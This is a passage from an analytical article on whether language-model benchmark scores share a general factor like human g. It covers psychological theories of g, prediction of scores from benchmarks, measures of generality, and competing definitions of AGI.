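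The statistician Cosma Shalizi simulated a version of Thomson's model in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007). Each of eleven tests drew a different number of abilities from a shared pool of 500 and also had abilities of its own, for a total of 2,766 independent abilities. In the scores of 1,000 simulated people, one factor accounted for 47.8 percent of the variance and passed a standard check that a single factor is enough. The average over 1,000 new simulations was 29 percent.

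Shalizi thinks the sampling model's biggest problem is that it passes this check so easily, because real batteries such as the Wechsler tests fail it. The language model data also fail it, since a one-factor model fitted Ilić and Gignac's twelve tests poorly. Purely random sampling is therefore too simple for both people and language models, and some processes must be used mainly for particular kinds of test.

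Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) revived the theory in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*. Conway and colleagues explain that, in this version, people with more bonds have a greater mental capacity. In *Measuring mental capacity*, Bartholomew and two colleagues later showed how to fit the bonds model to test scores. They concluded that the bonds model is statistically indistinguishable from the g model, even though the two describe the brain very differently.

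Tredoux objects that a process able to contribute to any test is already a piece of general ability, so Thomson merely cut g into small parts. This is partly a dispute about words, but the two accounts differ because in Thomson's model, improving any one process would raise scores only slightly, and only on the tests that use it. Tredoux also points out that hard problems often have steps that depend on one another, so solving them requires coordination as well as more processes.

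Jensen and the psychologist Hans Eysenck objected that brain damage sometimes causes very specific impairments, and that repeating digits forwards often correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards, although the two tasks should share many processes. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that all of this evidence is robust.

### Abilities that help each other grow

Han van der Maas and his colleagues proposed another explanation, mutualism, in 2006. They adapted equations that ecologists use for species that benefit one another. In their model, each ability grows towards a limit set by genes and environment, and the other abilities help it grow. For example, language helps children reason, and reasoning helps them learn language. The limits are uncorrelated, so the model starts without a single source of differences.

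If every ability helps every other with the same strength c, growth stops when

final level of an ability = its own limit + c × the sum of the other abilities' final levels

Someone with a high limit for vocabulary therefore ends up slightly better at everything. Van der Maas and colleagues note that equal interactions imply exactly the same covariances as a one-factor model with equal loadings.

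For twelve abilities whose limits vary equally, with one perfectly reliable test of each, solving the equation gives

correlation = (2b + 12b²)/(1 + 2b + 12b²), where b = c/(1 − 11c)

Raising the correlation from 0.47 to 0.73 requires increasing c, the strength of the interactions between abilities, from 0.063 to 0.074. This small increase is enough because each gain feeds back through all the other abilities. The gap between people and language models could therefore come from slightly more transfer between skills.

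Gilles Gignac, who later co-authored the 591-model study, argued against mutualism on the grounds that it should make the correlations grow through childhood, whereas g appears stable from about age three. Van der Maas and Kan replied that his main premise was wrong. The German Wechsler analyses discussed earlier also cast doubt on a stable g, but they don't show the steady rise Gignac expected from mutualism.

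### Shared bottlenecks

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory, from 2016, is a version of sampling that identifies the kinds of process that tests draw on. Many different tests draw on executive processes, which control attention, for example by keeping a goal in mind or ignoring distractions. Fewer tests draw on verbal or spatial processes. No single process is necessary for every question, so the theory includes no general ability.

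Conway and colleagues also explain that, in this theory, strength in one spatial process can make up for weakness in another, but not for weakness in an executive process. The chance of answering correctly is the product of the chances of meeting each kind of demand. If someone has a 90 percent chance of meeting a puzzle's spatial demands and a 50 percent chance of meeting its executive demands, they have a 45 percent chance of solving it. Perfect spatial ability would increase this to only 50 percent, while raising the executive chance to 90 percent would increase it to 81 percent.

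Weak executive processes lower performance on many unrelated tests. According to Conway and colleagues, the theory explains both group factors and the weaker correlations between tests among more able people. Its main gap, which they acknowledge, is that it doesn't specify which executive processes matter or how they are related.

### Why a higher share favours none of them

The general factor's share of the variance rises if general differences grow or specific differences shrink. Suppose general differences account for 47 percent of the variance in each human test and specific differences for 53 percent. Tripling the general variance or cutting the specific variance by two thirds would raise the general share to 73 percent. A stronger general factor in language models could therefore mean that they differ more in overall ability, or that they have fewer particular strengths and weaknesses.

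The explanations can also work together. In Thomson's model with 1,000 processes and f = 0.47, if an outside influence makes every pair of processes correlate at just 0.002, the correlation between tests rises from 0.47 to 0.73. This happens because each test adds up 470 processes, so the shared influence accumulates. Detecting a correlation that small between two individual processes would take an enormous sample. Van der Maas and colleagues think that a central ability, sampling and mutualism may all contribute to human g.

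### Candidate causes in training

Training compute, the total calculation used to train a model, is the closest counterpart to Spearman's mental energy. A model with more parameters, trained with more compute, can learn more about every subject. But compute is an input to training rather than an ability. It could improve one general mechanism, thousands of separate processes, or the transfer between skills, so evidence that compute matters would fit all four accounts.

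Krakauer suggests a way to connect the dispute between Spearman and Thomson to language models. If the general factor comes from the models' shared architecture (the design of the network) and their shared task of predicting text, it would be closer to the real mechanism Spearman believed in. If it comes from shared training text, or from later models being better, it would be closer to a statistical summary.

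A general factor describes differences between models. Features that every model shares can't produce those differences, so shared text and architecture must affect the general factor indirectly. Most developers train on overlapping collections of internet text that cover law, medicine, programming and many other subjects. A developer who trains for longer or selects better text therefore tends to improve a model in all these subjects at once. People are more likely to specialise, because studying law leaves less time for studying medicine. Similar text and designs could strengthen the general factor by removing differences in specific subjects, even if models varied no more than people in overall ability.

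Mutualism would apply if learning one skill during training made others easier to learn, for example if practice at programming improved mathematical reasoning. Under process overlap theory, the cause could be bottlenecks such as following instructions or keeping track of a long text. A model that is bad at these would score lower on many benchmarks, regardless of what it knows about their subjects.

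Developers could also strengthen the general factor. Krakauer points out that they optimise their models against known benchmarks, which creates a feedback loop that psychological testing lacks. A well-funded company can have separate teams improve its models' scores in mathematics, programming and science. This would produce a general factor even if the three abilities had nothing in common inside the model. Developers can also weaken the factor by each concentrating on different skills, which may explain the clusters Krakauer found beneath it.

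### How much parameter count explains

Ilić and Gignac had parameter counts for 577 models, after excluding two exceptionally large ones. Parameter count correlated at 0.54 with scores on the general factor (95 percent confidence interval 0.48 to 0.59). Squaring that correlation shows that parameter count explains 29 percent of the variance in those scores, slightly more than the 25 percent they state. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line explains about 6 percentage points more, and squaring the rank correlation gives the 38 percent used earlier. Parameter count therefore leaves 62 to 71 percent of the variance unexplained.

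General factor scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters, levelled off between 10 and 20 billion, and then rose slowly up to 80 billion. Some of this flattening comes from measuring size in billions of parameters instead of multiples. Going from 100 million to 10 billion parameters is a hundredfold increase, while 30 to 80 billion is less than threefold.

Size also can't explain most of the correlation between the tests. If the tests correlated only because size affects the general factor, their correlation would be 0.19 to 0.25 instead of 0.73.

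Parameter count is an incomplete measure of training. A 2022 study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, which Ilić and Gignac cite, found that compute is best used by increasing model size and training text in equal proportion. Adding parameters without adding text brings smaller gains. Ilić and Gignac did not have enough information about training text, architecture or fine-tuning to test whether these explain what parameter count does not.

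A language model's size accounts for only 47 percent of the variance in the dominant factor, even in the data that led Kearns to call the general factor a proxy for scale. Kearns then fitted a statistical model that included size and allowed scores to follow S-shaped curves. In that model, three main factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41, 36 and 14 percent of the common variance.

Kearns takes this as evidence that the general factor was illusory. But the S-shaped model gave almost the same three factors, at 41, 37 and 14 percent, without controlling for size, so the change came from transforming the scores. All three factors also rose with size, so a broader general factor may still connect them. Kearns acknowledges that the data are observational and can't establish causes.

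### Experiments that could separate the causes

Researchers can test causes more directly in language models than in people because they can train models that differ in only one respect. Ilić and Gignac describe one such experiment, in which researchers trained versions of Google's PaLM 2 with 3.86, 7.05, 9.50 and 16.1 billion parameters and tested them on 27 benchmarks. Performance improved with size, though not in a straight line on every test. This is better evidence that size causes broad improvement than a correlation across unrelated models would be. But four versions of one model are too few to measure a general factor, and broad improvement is compatible with all four accounts.

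Similar experiments could keep size fixed and vary the training text, the architecture or the amount of compute. If the general factor stayed strong among models trained on the same text with the same compute, differences in text or compute couldn't be its main cause. Comparing existing models within one family, such as the different sizes of Llama 3.1, is an easier approximation, since they share much of their design and training.

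To separate the four psychological accounts, researchers would have to change a particular skill or part of a network and see which other abilities change. Kearns suggests intervening on the circuits inside models that are linked to particular capabilities. The accounts lead to different expectations:

| Account | Extra training in one subject | Disabling a small part of a trained network |
|---|---|---|
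| Single ability | Other subjects improve only if the general ability does, and then all of them should | Some parts affect every test, roughly in line with its general loading |
| Many small processes | Other tests improve to the extent that they use the same processes | Only the tests that use that part get worse, and only slightly |
| Mutual growth | Gains spread to other subjects as training continues | Other abilities need not suffer at once, because they have already grown |
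| Shared bottlenecks | Scores improve little if the bottleneck lies elsewhere | Losing an executive process affects many tests, while losing a specialised one affects few |

Mutualism also predicts that the correlations between skills start low and rise during training. Researchers could check this by training many models and testing them at several stages. Gignac and van der Maas disputed whether the same rise occurs in children.

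Shalizi suggests another approach in *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), which uses the test scores. If only one factor and random error affected the scores, the language models' error-free scores would all lie along a single line. Thomson's model appears to impose no such limit, because it has more processes than tests. Ilić and Gignac's data already rule out the strict one-factor version, provided their reliability estimates are about right. Error accounts for about 3 percent of the variance in a typical test and the general factor for 66 percent, so most of the remaining 31 percent must come from real differences in narrower abilities. The data would still fit a single general ability that works alongside these narrower ones.

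New benchmarks could show how much developers' efforts contribute to the general factor. If scores correlate mainly because developers work on all the well-known tests at once, the correlations should be weaker on tests that no developer has seen.

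## What a strong general factor lets us predict about a model

When benchmark scores share a strong general factor, a model that ranks high on several benchmarks will probably rank high on similar ones it hasn't been tested on. This prediction is more accurate when the correlations between benchmarks are larger, and it doesn't require knowing what causes them.

### From one benchmark to another

Suppose two tests correlate at r, and we know how many standard deviations a model scored above or below average on one of them. The best straight-line prediction for the other is

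predicted score = r × known score

This prediction explains a fraction r² of the variance in the second test, and its errors have a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). The average correlation in Ilić and Gignac's data is 0.73, so one benchmark explains 53 percent of the variance in another. A typical correlation between human tests is 0.47, so one test explains 22 percent of the variance in another.

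Some predictions for individual people and language models will still be far off. If we always guessed the average score, our errors would have a standard deviation of 1. Knowing one other score reduces this to 0.88 for people and 0.68 for models.

Averaging several benchmarks improves the prediction. If k tests all correlate at r with one another and with a new test, their average explains this fraction of the new test's variance:

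fraction explained = kr²/(1 + (k − 1)r)

| | Correlation 0.47 | Correlation 0.73 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by one test | 22% | 53% |
| Standard deviation of the errors | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Pairs of test-takers in the same order on both tests | 66% | 76% |
| Chance of scoring below average on the second test after scoring one standard deviation above on the first | 30% | 14% |
| Variance explained by the average of eleven tests | 43% | 71% |
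| Limit with very many tests | 47% | 73% |

The limit in the last row equals r because even a perfect measure of the general factor cannot predict the part of a score that is specific to the new test.

All these figures are based on the assumption that the new benchmark resembles the old ones as much as the old ones resemble each other. They also describe a model's standing relative to other models. To predict its percentage score, we need to know how hard the new benchmark is, usually from the results of models that have already taken it.

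### Predicting 112 tasks from 16 questions

Krumdick and colleagues tested how few questions such a prediction needs. They had the answers of 65 models to 109,564 questions. In each of 20 runs, they fitted their method to the full results of 55 models. They then gave it a few answers from each of the other ten models and used it to predict those models' scores on tasks that none of these answers came from.

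The method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse single test questions. In its basic form,

probability of a correct answer = 1/(1 + e^−a(ability − difficulty))

where a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Krumdick and colleagues extended this to several abilities, including a general one that affects every question. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of the model's abilities and picks the question that should most reduce the uncertainty in its predictions.

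The predictions for 112 unseen tasks were off by an average of just under 7 percentage points after 16 questions and just under 6 after 128. Chance accounts for some of this error, because each score being predicted came from only 128 questions and could easily be 3 points too high or too low.

Using eight times as many questions therefore improved the predictions by only about a point. Extra questions helped more when the method used answers from a single task to predict the model's score on other questions from that task: the average error fell from 5.5 points with 16 questions to 3.4 with 128. A few answers from any mix of tasks are enough to roughly estimate a model's general level, but its strengths and weaknesses on a task show up mainly in its answers to that task.

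Krumdick and colleagues used three dimensions, the most that parallel analysis supported, although the first component alone explained almost 70 percent of the variance. A one-dimensional version was about as accurate with 16 questions, but with 128 the three-dimensional version was more accurate on every task, and its advantage on competition mathematics had grown. The extra dimensions therefore help once there are enough answers to measure them. Other numbers of dimensions sometimes did better in later checks, but Krumdick and colleagues kept three to avoid choosing a number that happened to suit the test results.

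They also made the method favour questions that take fewer tokens (words or pieces of words) to run. This cut the number of tokens a model had to process and write from 141,000 to 22,000 for an error of 7 points.

The ten test models in each run were drawn at random from the same collection as the other 55, so the study doesn't show how well the method would work on a new generation of models. Nearly all the tasks were short, with clear right answers. Krumdick and colleagues tried the method on one reasoning model, Sonnet 4.6, and found no significant loss of accuracy across 16 tasks.

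### When a factor count and a prediction disagree

Zhu asked whether benchmarks that imitate paid work measure something a general score misses. The study's twelve benchmarks included four of these, which Zhu calls economic benchmarks: GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench v2.1 (command-line tasks), and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking (customer service using software tools). Zhu set the hypotheses and thresholds before analysing the data.

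The economic benchmarks failed the structural test, which required them to form a factor of their own. Zhu applied parallel analysis to the scores of 96 model configurations before and after removing the effect of release date, and it kept only one factor each time. Before the adjustment, the first component accounted for 79.4 percent of the variance.

Zhu held out one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks, summarized either as a plain average or as three factors. To keep the comparison fair, in each round Zhu estimated the factors from four fifths of the configurations and predicted scores for the remaining fifth.

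The plain average explained 77.1 percent of the variance in the hidden benchmarks, and the three factors explained 80.8 percent. The equal-correlation formula also gives 77 percent for eleven tests that correlate at 0.79, the average in these data. Using the three factors instead of the plain average reduced the mean squared error by 0.037, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.019 to 0.055. The typical error fell from 0.47 to 0.43 standard deviations.

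The two results are compatible, because a dimension too small to pass parallel analysis can still improve predictions slightly. The three factors also reduced the error on the eight non-economic benchmarks, by 0.048 on average, so the improvement wasn't specific to the economic ones. If the gain is real, it suggests that the whole battery contains more than one dimension, not that there is a separate ability for paid work.

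The evidence for those extra dimensions is modest. The three factors predicted better than the plain average only with linear methods. With two methods based on decision trees, they did worse on all four economic benchmarks, although those methods were less accurate overall. Some of the gain could also come from better weighting, because a plain average counts every benchmark equally even if some are more informative. Comparing the three factors with a single well-estimated general factor would help settle this. Zhu tried the first factor alone, but it came from the three-factor solution and explained only 11 percent of the variance, so it was a poor substitute for a general factor.

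Even the best predictions were far off for some models. Three factors explained 88 percent of the variance in GDPval scores, but a version of Grok 4.3 without reasoning scored 1.14 standard deviations higher than predicted. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell short of its predicted score by one of the largest margins.

Much of the predictable variance comes from progress over time. Release date and scale alone explained 46 percent of the variance in the economic benchmarks, which is little help to a buyer choosing between models released in the same month. For models with the same release date, the earlier estimate of the correlation between two benchmarks was 0.65, which means that one benchmark explains 42 percent of the variance in another.

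### Predicting strong models from weaker ones

Kearns set the harder task of predicting the strongest models' scores from those of weaker ones. The study compares three ways of extracting abilities from benchmark scores. A plain factor model separates shared ability from error but leaves out the size of the language model. A method based on principal components, which Yangjun Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses an S-shaped curve to predict new tasks but counts test-specific error as ability. Kearns's own "structured capabilities" model allows for error, uses S-shaped curves, and includes size as an influence on each ability.

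Kearns held out each of the 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks in turn and estimated the models' abilities from the other 18. Kearns then fit the relationship between those abilities and the lowest 80 percent of scores on the held-out task, and used it to predict the top 20 percent. The errors below are on a transformed scale, so they are useful only for comparing methods.

| Method | Mean squared error, lowest 80% | Mean squared error, top 20% |
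|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| Five principal components | 0.91 | 1.47 |
| Size alone | 1.70 | 3.56 |

The structured model had a smaller error than principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). If the two methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 7 would happen about a third of the time. One task, which involves working out when someone could have been free during the day, accounts for 70 percent of the average difference. Without it, the errors are 0.89 and 0.99.

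The table omits the plain factor model because Kearns compared it only on how well it fitted the data. Adding size improved two measures of fit that penalise complexity but slightly worsened the others. The study therefore doesn't show whether size helps a factor model predict new tasks.

The study shows that abilities estimated from benchmarks predict a model's score on a hidden task much better than size alone does. This is evidence that these abilities are not merely proxies for size, although the five components include narrower abilities as well as a general one. All 19 tasks came from one multiple-choice benchmark, so the hidden task was never very different from the others.

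### What g predicts at school and at work

Krumdick and colleagues, Zhu and Kearns all predict benchmark scores from other benchmark scores. Psychologists also check whether g predicts outcomes beyond the tests used to measure it, such as exam results or performance at work.

School results are the strongest example of g predicting an outcome. Marginal Revolution's *Intelligence predicts educational achievement pretty well* (2019) quotes a study that followed more than 70,000 English children for five years. Their g at age 11 correlated at 0.81 with a general factor in the GCSEs, the national exams they took at 16. Their g at 11 explained 58.6 percent of the variance in mathematics, 48 percent in English and 18.1 percent in art and design.

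Other influences mattered too. Among children with average g, 58 percent got at least five GCSEs at grades A* to C. Girls had no advantage in g but did better than boys in every subject except physics.

The figures for work are lower and more disputed. A well-known 1998 estimate put the correlation between general cognitive ability and job performance at 0.51. A 2022 reanalysis lowered it to 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) used only studies from this century, covering 40,740 people in 153 samples, and found a correlation of 0.16, or 0.22 after corrections. At 0.22, general cognitive ability accounts for about 5 percent of the variance in job performance.

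Part of the dispute is about range restriction, which lowers the correlation because employers tend to hire the more able applicants. Correcting for it requires knowing how the employer selected people. *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, which defends the 2022 reanalysis, notes that studies of current employees often don't report this.

The choice of outcome matters at least as much. Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, point out that the low figures come from supervisors' ratings. They report that reasoning tests correlate at 0.17 to 0.31 with such ratings, but at 0.43 to 0.62 with work simulations, in which people carry out or describe typical job tasks. The uncorrected correlation between the ratings and the simulations is only 0.20.

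Cucina and Hayes argue that supervisors' ratings depend too much on social factors and on how much of the work the supervisor sees. In one of their examples, reasoning correlated at 0.27 with how well people could shoot a handgun at a stationary target, which is higher than the correlation general ability seems to have with overall job performance. Critics reply that hands-on tests measure what people can do at their best, not what they usually do. Simulations also resemble ability tests more than daily work does, which probably raises the correlation. The debate continues, and *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) maintains that the evidence supports using cognitive ability tests to select employees.

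### Outside tests for language models

GDPval is the closest thing to a work simulation for language models. Judges compare pairs of models' outputs on professional tasks, and each model is rated by how often they prefer its work. The table compares how well benchmarks predict these ratings with how well tests predict human outcomes. The human figures for jobs are corrected for measurement error in the outcome and for range restriction, but those for exam subjects are uncorrected, as far as the published summary indicates.

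| Predictor | Outcome | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| g at age 11 | GCSE mathematics | 59% |
| g at age 11 | GCSE art and design | 18% |
| Reasoning tests | Work simulations | 18–38% |
| General cognitive ability | Job performance, this century | 5% |
| Three factors from eleven benchmarks | GDPval | 88% |

The 88 percent doesn't mean that benchmarks predict a model's usefulness at work better than g predicts a person's. GDPval is still a benchmark, and the same company ran it and the other eleven. The models also ranged widely in age and ability. Zhu says the results leave open whether high scores carry over to real professional tasks with tools and interaction.

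User preferences are another possible outside criterion, and Chatbot Arena collects them by asking people to choose between two models' answers. Like supervisors' ratings, these preferences reflect more than ability. Kearns cites evidence that selective reporting by companies has distorted the Arena's rankings. A more direct measure would be performance on the work that models actually do. Krumdick and colleagues give the example of checking whether a programming benchmark predicts how well a model handles changes to real software projects.

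Any such study would face range restriction too, because businesses mostly use the strongest models. If two measures correlate at 0.73 across all models, they will correlate at about 0.54 among models in the top half on one of them, and about 0.40 among those in the top tenth. Among that top tenth, the benchmark would explain only 16 percent of the variance in performance at work, even though the relationship between the two hadn't changed.

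## Why a strong general factor does not show breadth of ability

Breadth is the range of tasks that one model can do to a stated standard. A general factor can't measure breadth because the calculation begins by subtracting each test's average score, which removes the information about how well the models did overall. A strong factor helps to predict where a model will rank on similar benchmarks, but the top-ranked model may still have a low score, and all the models tested may fail at the same kind of task.

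### Strong factors without ability, and ability without a factor

Suppose three models take three tests, each marked out of 100.

| Model | Law | Biology | Map reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Every pair of tests correlates at 1, so the first principal component accounts for 100 percent of the variance, even though none of the models is any good at law, biology or maps.

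Four better models take the same tests.

| Model | Law | Biology | Map reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 91 | 91 | 91 |
| E | 91 | 89 | 89 |
| F | 89 | 91 | 89 |
| G | 89 | 89 | 91 |

Now every correlation is exactly 0, and the first component accounts for 33 percent of the variance, the lowest share possible with three tests. All four models do well on all three tests, but the small differences between them on one test are unrelated to those on another. Something similar can happen with real benchmarks as models approach full marks, so the general factor may weaken while models become good at more things.

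Another three models take these tests and one more.

| Model | Law | Biology | Map reading | Shape counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 70 | 70 | 10 | 0 |
| I | 80 | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| J | 90 | 90 | 20 | 0 |

Scores in law, biology and map reading correlate at 1, and the first component again accounts for 100 percent of their variance, although the best model gets only a fifth of the map questions right. The analysis cannot include shape counting because its scores have a standard deviation of 0, and standardising them would mean dividing by zero.

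Abdelkarim, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Intelligence of large language models*, gave 18 models an IQ test with 14 sections. According to Petrova (2026), in *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests*, every model scored zero on questions that asked how many shapes were hidden in a larger overlapping pattern. A factor analysis would have had to leave those questions out. Researchers also remove tests that are too hard for many models, as Ilić did in 2023, so the 85 percent in that study describes only the remaining tests.

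A strong general factor does rule out one kind of narrowness. If each developer built a specialist, the best model at law would have no advantage in biology, and the tests would correlate weakly or even negatively. This is why Ilić and Gignac suggest that a general factor would be evidence of capabilities beyond narrow specialisation. They are right that current models don't differ mainly in what they specialise in. But the same is true of models H, I and J, and all three are very bad at counting shapes.

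### A generality measure for a single agent

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) argues that g describes a population, so a population with a strong general factor can still contain a few specialists. Adding many copies of one unusual system can also make the others look like the exceptions. The paper therefore proposes a measure of generality that can be applied to a single person, animal or machine.

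How evenly an agent scores across tasks can be a misleading measure of its breadth. Suppose two agents each take six tasks of four questions and get 15 of the 24 questions right. The first scores 50 or 75 percent on every task. The second gets almost everything right on four tasks and nothing right on the other two. The first looks more general, but regrouping the questions by subject shows that it fails every question in one subject, even the easy ones, while the second does well until the questions become hard.

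Hernández-Orallo and colleagues group questions by difficulty instead. They call an agent fully general if it can do all tasks up to some level of difficulty, whatever that level is. An assistant that could do a huge range of simple things and nothing else would be very general but not very capable.

The calculation starts from ψ(h), the proportion of tasks of difficulty h that the agent gets right. Then

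capability = ∫ ψ(h) dh

M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh

spread = √(2M − capability²)

generality = 1/spread

Capability is the area under the curve of success against difficulty. M gives more weight to successes on harder tasks. An agent that solves every task up to difficulty c and none beyond it has a capability of c and an M of c²/2, so its spread is 0 and its generality is infinite. If it solved some harder tasks and failed the same number of easier ones, its capability would stay the same, but M and the spread would rise. When the chance of success falls with difficulty along a normal curve, the spread is the standard deviation of that curve.

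To compare tests with different difficulty scales, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also define a normalised generality. If difficulty runs from 0 to q, it depends on

1 − spread²/(capability × (q − capability))

Their printed formula takes the square root of a quantity that is negative for any agent that does better on easy tasks. The figures below therefore use the square root of its absolute value, with the sign then restored. The result is 1 for a fully general agent, 0 for one that does equally well at every difficulty, and −1 for one that solves only the hardest tasks.

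The table applies this to four invented agents on tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10, spread evenly.

| What the agent solves | Capability | M | Spread | Generality | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to difficulty 5, nothing beyond | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | Infinite | 1 |
| 75% of the easier half, 25% of the harder half | 5 | 18.75 | 3.54 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| Half of the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.20 | 0 |
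| Only tasks harder than 5 | 5 | 37.5 | 7.07 | 0.14 | −1 |

All four get half the tasks right and would tie on a leaderboard.

This measure can disagree with factor analysis in either direction. Suppose model C, which scores 30 on every test, gets 30 percent of the questions right at every difficulty. Its normalised generality is 0, although it belongs to a population whose general factor accounts for all the variance. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' claim that perfect correlations would imply perfect generality holds for single right-or-wrong questions, where each agent would have to pass them all or fail them all, but not for percentage scores. Conversely, fully general agents can produce weak correlations. If every agent solves everything up to its own limit of difficulty, a question that 80 percent of them can answer and one that 20 percent can answer will correlate at only 0.25.

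### Results for people, animals and machines

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to existing data from many sources and some new tests. The table gives a selection.

| Task | Tested | Source of the difficulty scale | Mean normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the best route through a maze | 496 people | The maze | 0.31 |
| Completing letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | Complexity of the series | 0.41 |
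| Recognising distorted images | People, macaques, 6 neural networks | Amount of distortion | 0.54 |
| Remembering odours | 10 rats | Number of odours | 0.28 |
| Classifying iris flowers | 419 classifiers | The data | 0.75–0.84 |
| Physical reasoning | 53 orangutans | Test-takers' scores | 0.74 |
| Video games | 23 AI systems and a human reference | Test-takers' scores | 0.83–0.88 |

These figures don't show that video-game programs are more general than people. In the last two rows, the difficulty scale comes from the scores, so an easy task is by definition one that most test-takers did well on. That makes nearly every test-taker look general, and it makes the measure depend on the population tested, which it was supposed to avoid.

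The maze results show that people can have high generality even when g is weak. No single factor accounted for more than 12 percent of the variance in the maze scores, yet some people solved nearly all the mazes up to their own limit. About 13 percent of the participants had a generality below zero, meaning that they failed more often on easier mazes than on harder ones.

On the letter series, two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most people. They solved some difficult series that fitted the pattern but failed simple ones that didn't. Among the 48 people, capability and generality correlated at 0.36, so there was no sign that generality declines as capability rises.

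Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that humans tend to be more general than other animals and the AI systems of the time, but their evidence is mixed. People were the most general group at recognising images, but that test covered only a small range of difficulty. On another benchmark, simple learning programs were more general than people. None of the AI systems was a large language model, although according to the paper such models were already reasonably good at a wide range of very simple tasks.

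### Hard for people, hard for machines

The measure depends heavily on how task difficulty is judged. Human results are the most convenient guide, but they can be a poor one for language models. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) ranked eighteen Vietnamese state exams by the average mark of human candidates and by the marks of several models. The human ranking correlated at 0.04 with that of Qwen3.5-27B and at between −0.14 and 0.22 with those of five closed models. Mathematics was the hardest exam for people, who averaged 4.78 out of 10, while Qwen3.5-27B got full marks. With only eighteen exams, the 95 percent confidence interval around 0.04 runs from about −0.44 to 0.50, so moderate agreement is possible but close agreement is unlikely.

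Haznitrama and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they compared what made their adapted neuropsychological tests harder for people with what made them harder for ten models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro correlated with people at 0.72 and 0.79, about as well as people correlated with each other. The correlations for the other eight models were near zero or negative.

A model that does well on the hardest exam and badly on an easier one therefore looks like a specialist on a human scale of difficulty, but might look general on a scale suited to machines. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues would prefer to measure difficulty by the resources a task requires, such as memory or computation. For the letter series, they used a measure that combines the length of the shortest program that can produce the series with the time it takes to run. Researchers have not agreed on an equivalent measure for tasks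 like writing a contract or debugging software.

### Rival definitions of general intelligence in machines

Some researchers think general intelligence in machines should mean this correlation. In *Defining intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) describe artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a reflection of the variance that artificial systems' performances share. Ilić and Gignac argue that psychologists observe general intelligence in people at all levels of ability, so it makes little sense to reserve the term for machines that reach a human level. They think it is better to treat AGI as a dimension on which systems differ, and then to measure where each system stands and what predicts its position.

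This definition has advantages. It applies the same criterion to people and machines, it doesn't require anyone to agree on a threshold, and it is testable, since benchmark scores might have turned out to be uncorrelated. But it classifies the invented models oddly. A, B and C would show AGI despite scoring 30 or less on everything, while D, E, F and G would not, despite scoring about 90. A system also couldn't show AGI without other systems to compare it with, however much it could do.

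Gignac and Szodorai also require novelty, defining artificial intelligence as a system's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal using computational algorithms. They count success on familiar problems as achievement or expertise. In 2024 they judged the evidence for artificial achievement to be better than the evidence for artificial intelligence.

Ilić and Gignac therefore leave open whether their own factor reflects intelligence or achievement. They call it "artificial general ability" partly for this reason and partly because they had no spatial tests. They discuss a challenge that Detterman set in 2011, after IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* Experts would write a new set of IQ tests, and the machine would have to take them without its builders adding data or methods to prepare it. Ilić and Gignac think that language models may partly meet this standard, because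 developers are not supposed to train them on the benchmarks. They also note that models make some errors that even people of fairly low ability would avoid.

The case for mere achievement has weakened since then, because AI has helped to produce results that no training text contained. One is computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites this progress as an example of recent gains. Such results are strong evidence of novelty, but only in mathematics.

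Other definitions are based on level and range of ability. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's older definition treats intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Gignac and Szodorai object that it doesn't say the goals must be novel. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they test for this in ten broad areas of ability. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, requires an AI to be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer. Mollick judged that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 almost met this standard but was still well behind people in important parts of many tasks, and called it "Jagged AGI".

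These definitions can apply to a single system, and none requires a correlation. Their weakness is that the verdict depends on which tasks count and how the results are combined. A system with full marks in nine of ten equally weighted areas and zero in the tenth would score 90 percent overall. A system could meet Mollick's definition and still fall short on nearly half of all computer tasks, because the definition requires only "most" of them.

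### Uneven profiles

The IQ study by Abdelkarim and colleagues shows that models can rank consistently and still share a weakness. The models' average IQ rose with size, from 89 for the smallest to 131 for large ones. But GPT-4 answered 79 percent of the verbal questions correctly and only 53 percent of the numerical ones, and no model correctly answered more than 20 percent of the questions that asked for the missing number in a sequence. The leading models had an IQ of about 125 on text and 103 on images.

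If people's verbal and visual IQs correlate at 0.6, about one person in twenty has a verbal IQ at least 22 points above their visual IQ, so a gap of that size is not extraordinary in humans. It would be much stranger for a person to do so well on text and score zero on the hidden shapes. However, these models were of the GPT-4 generation, and current ones are far stronger.

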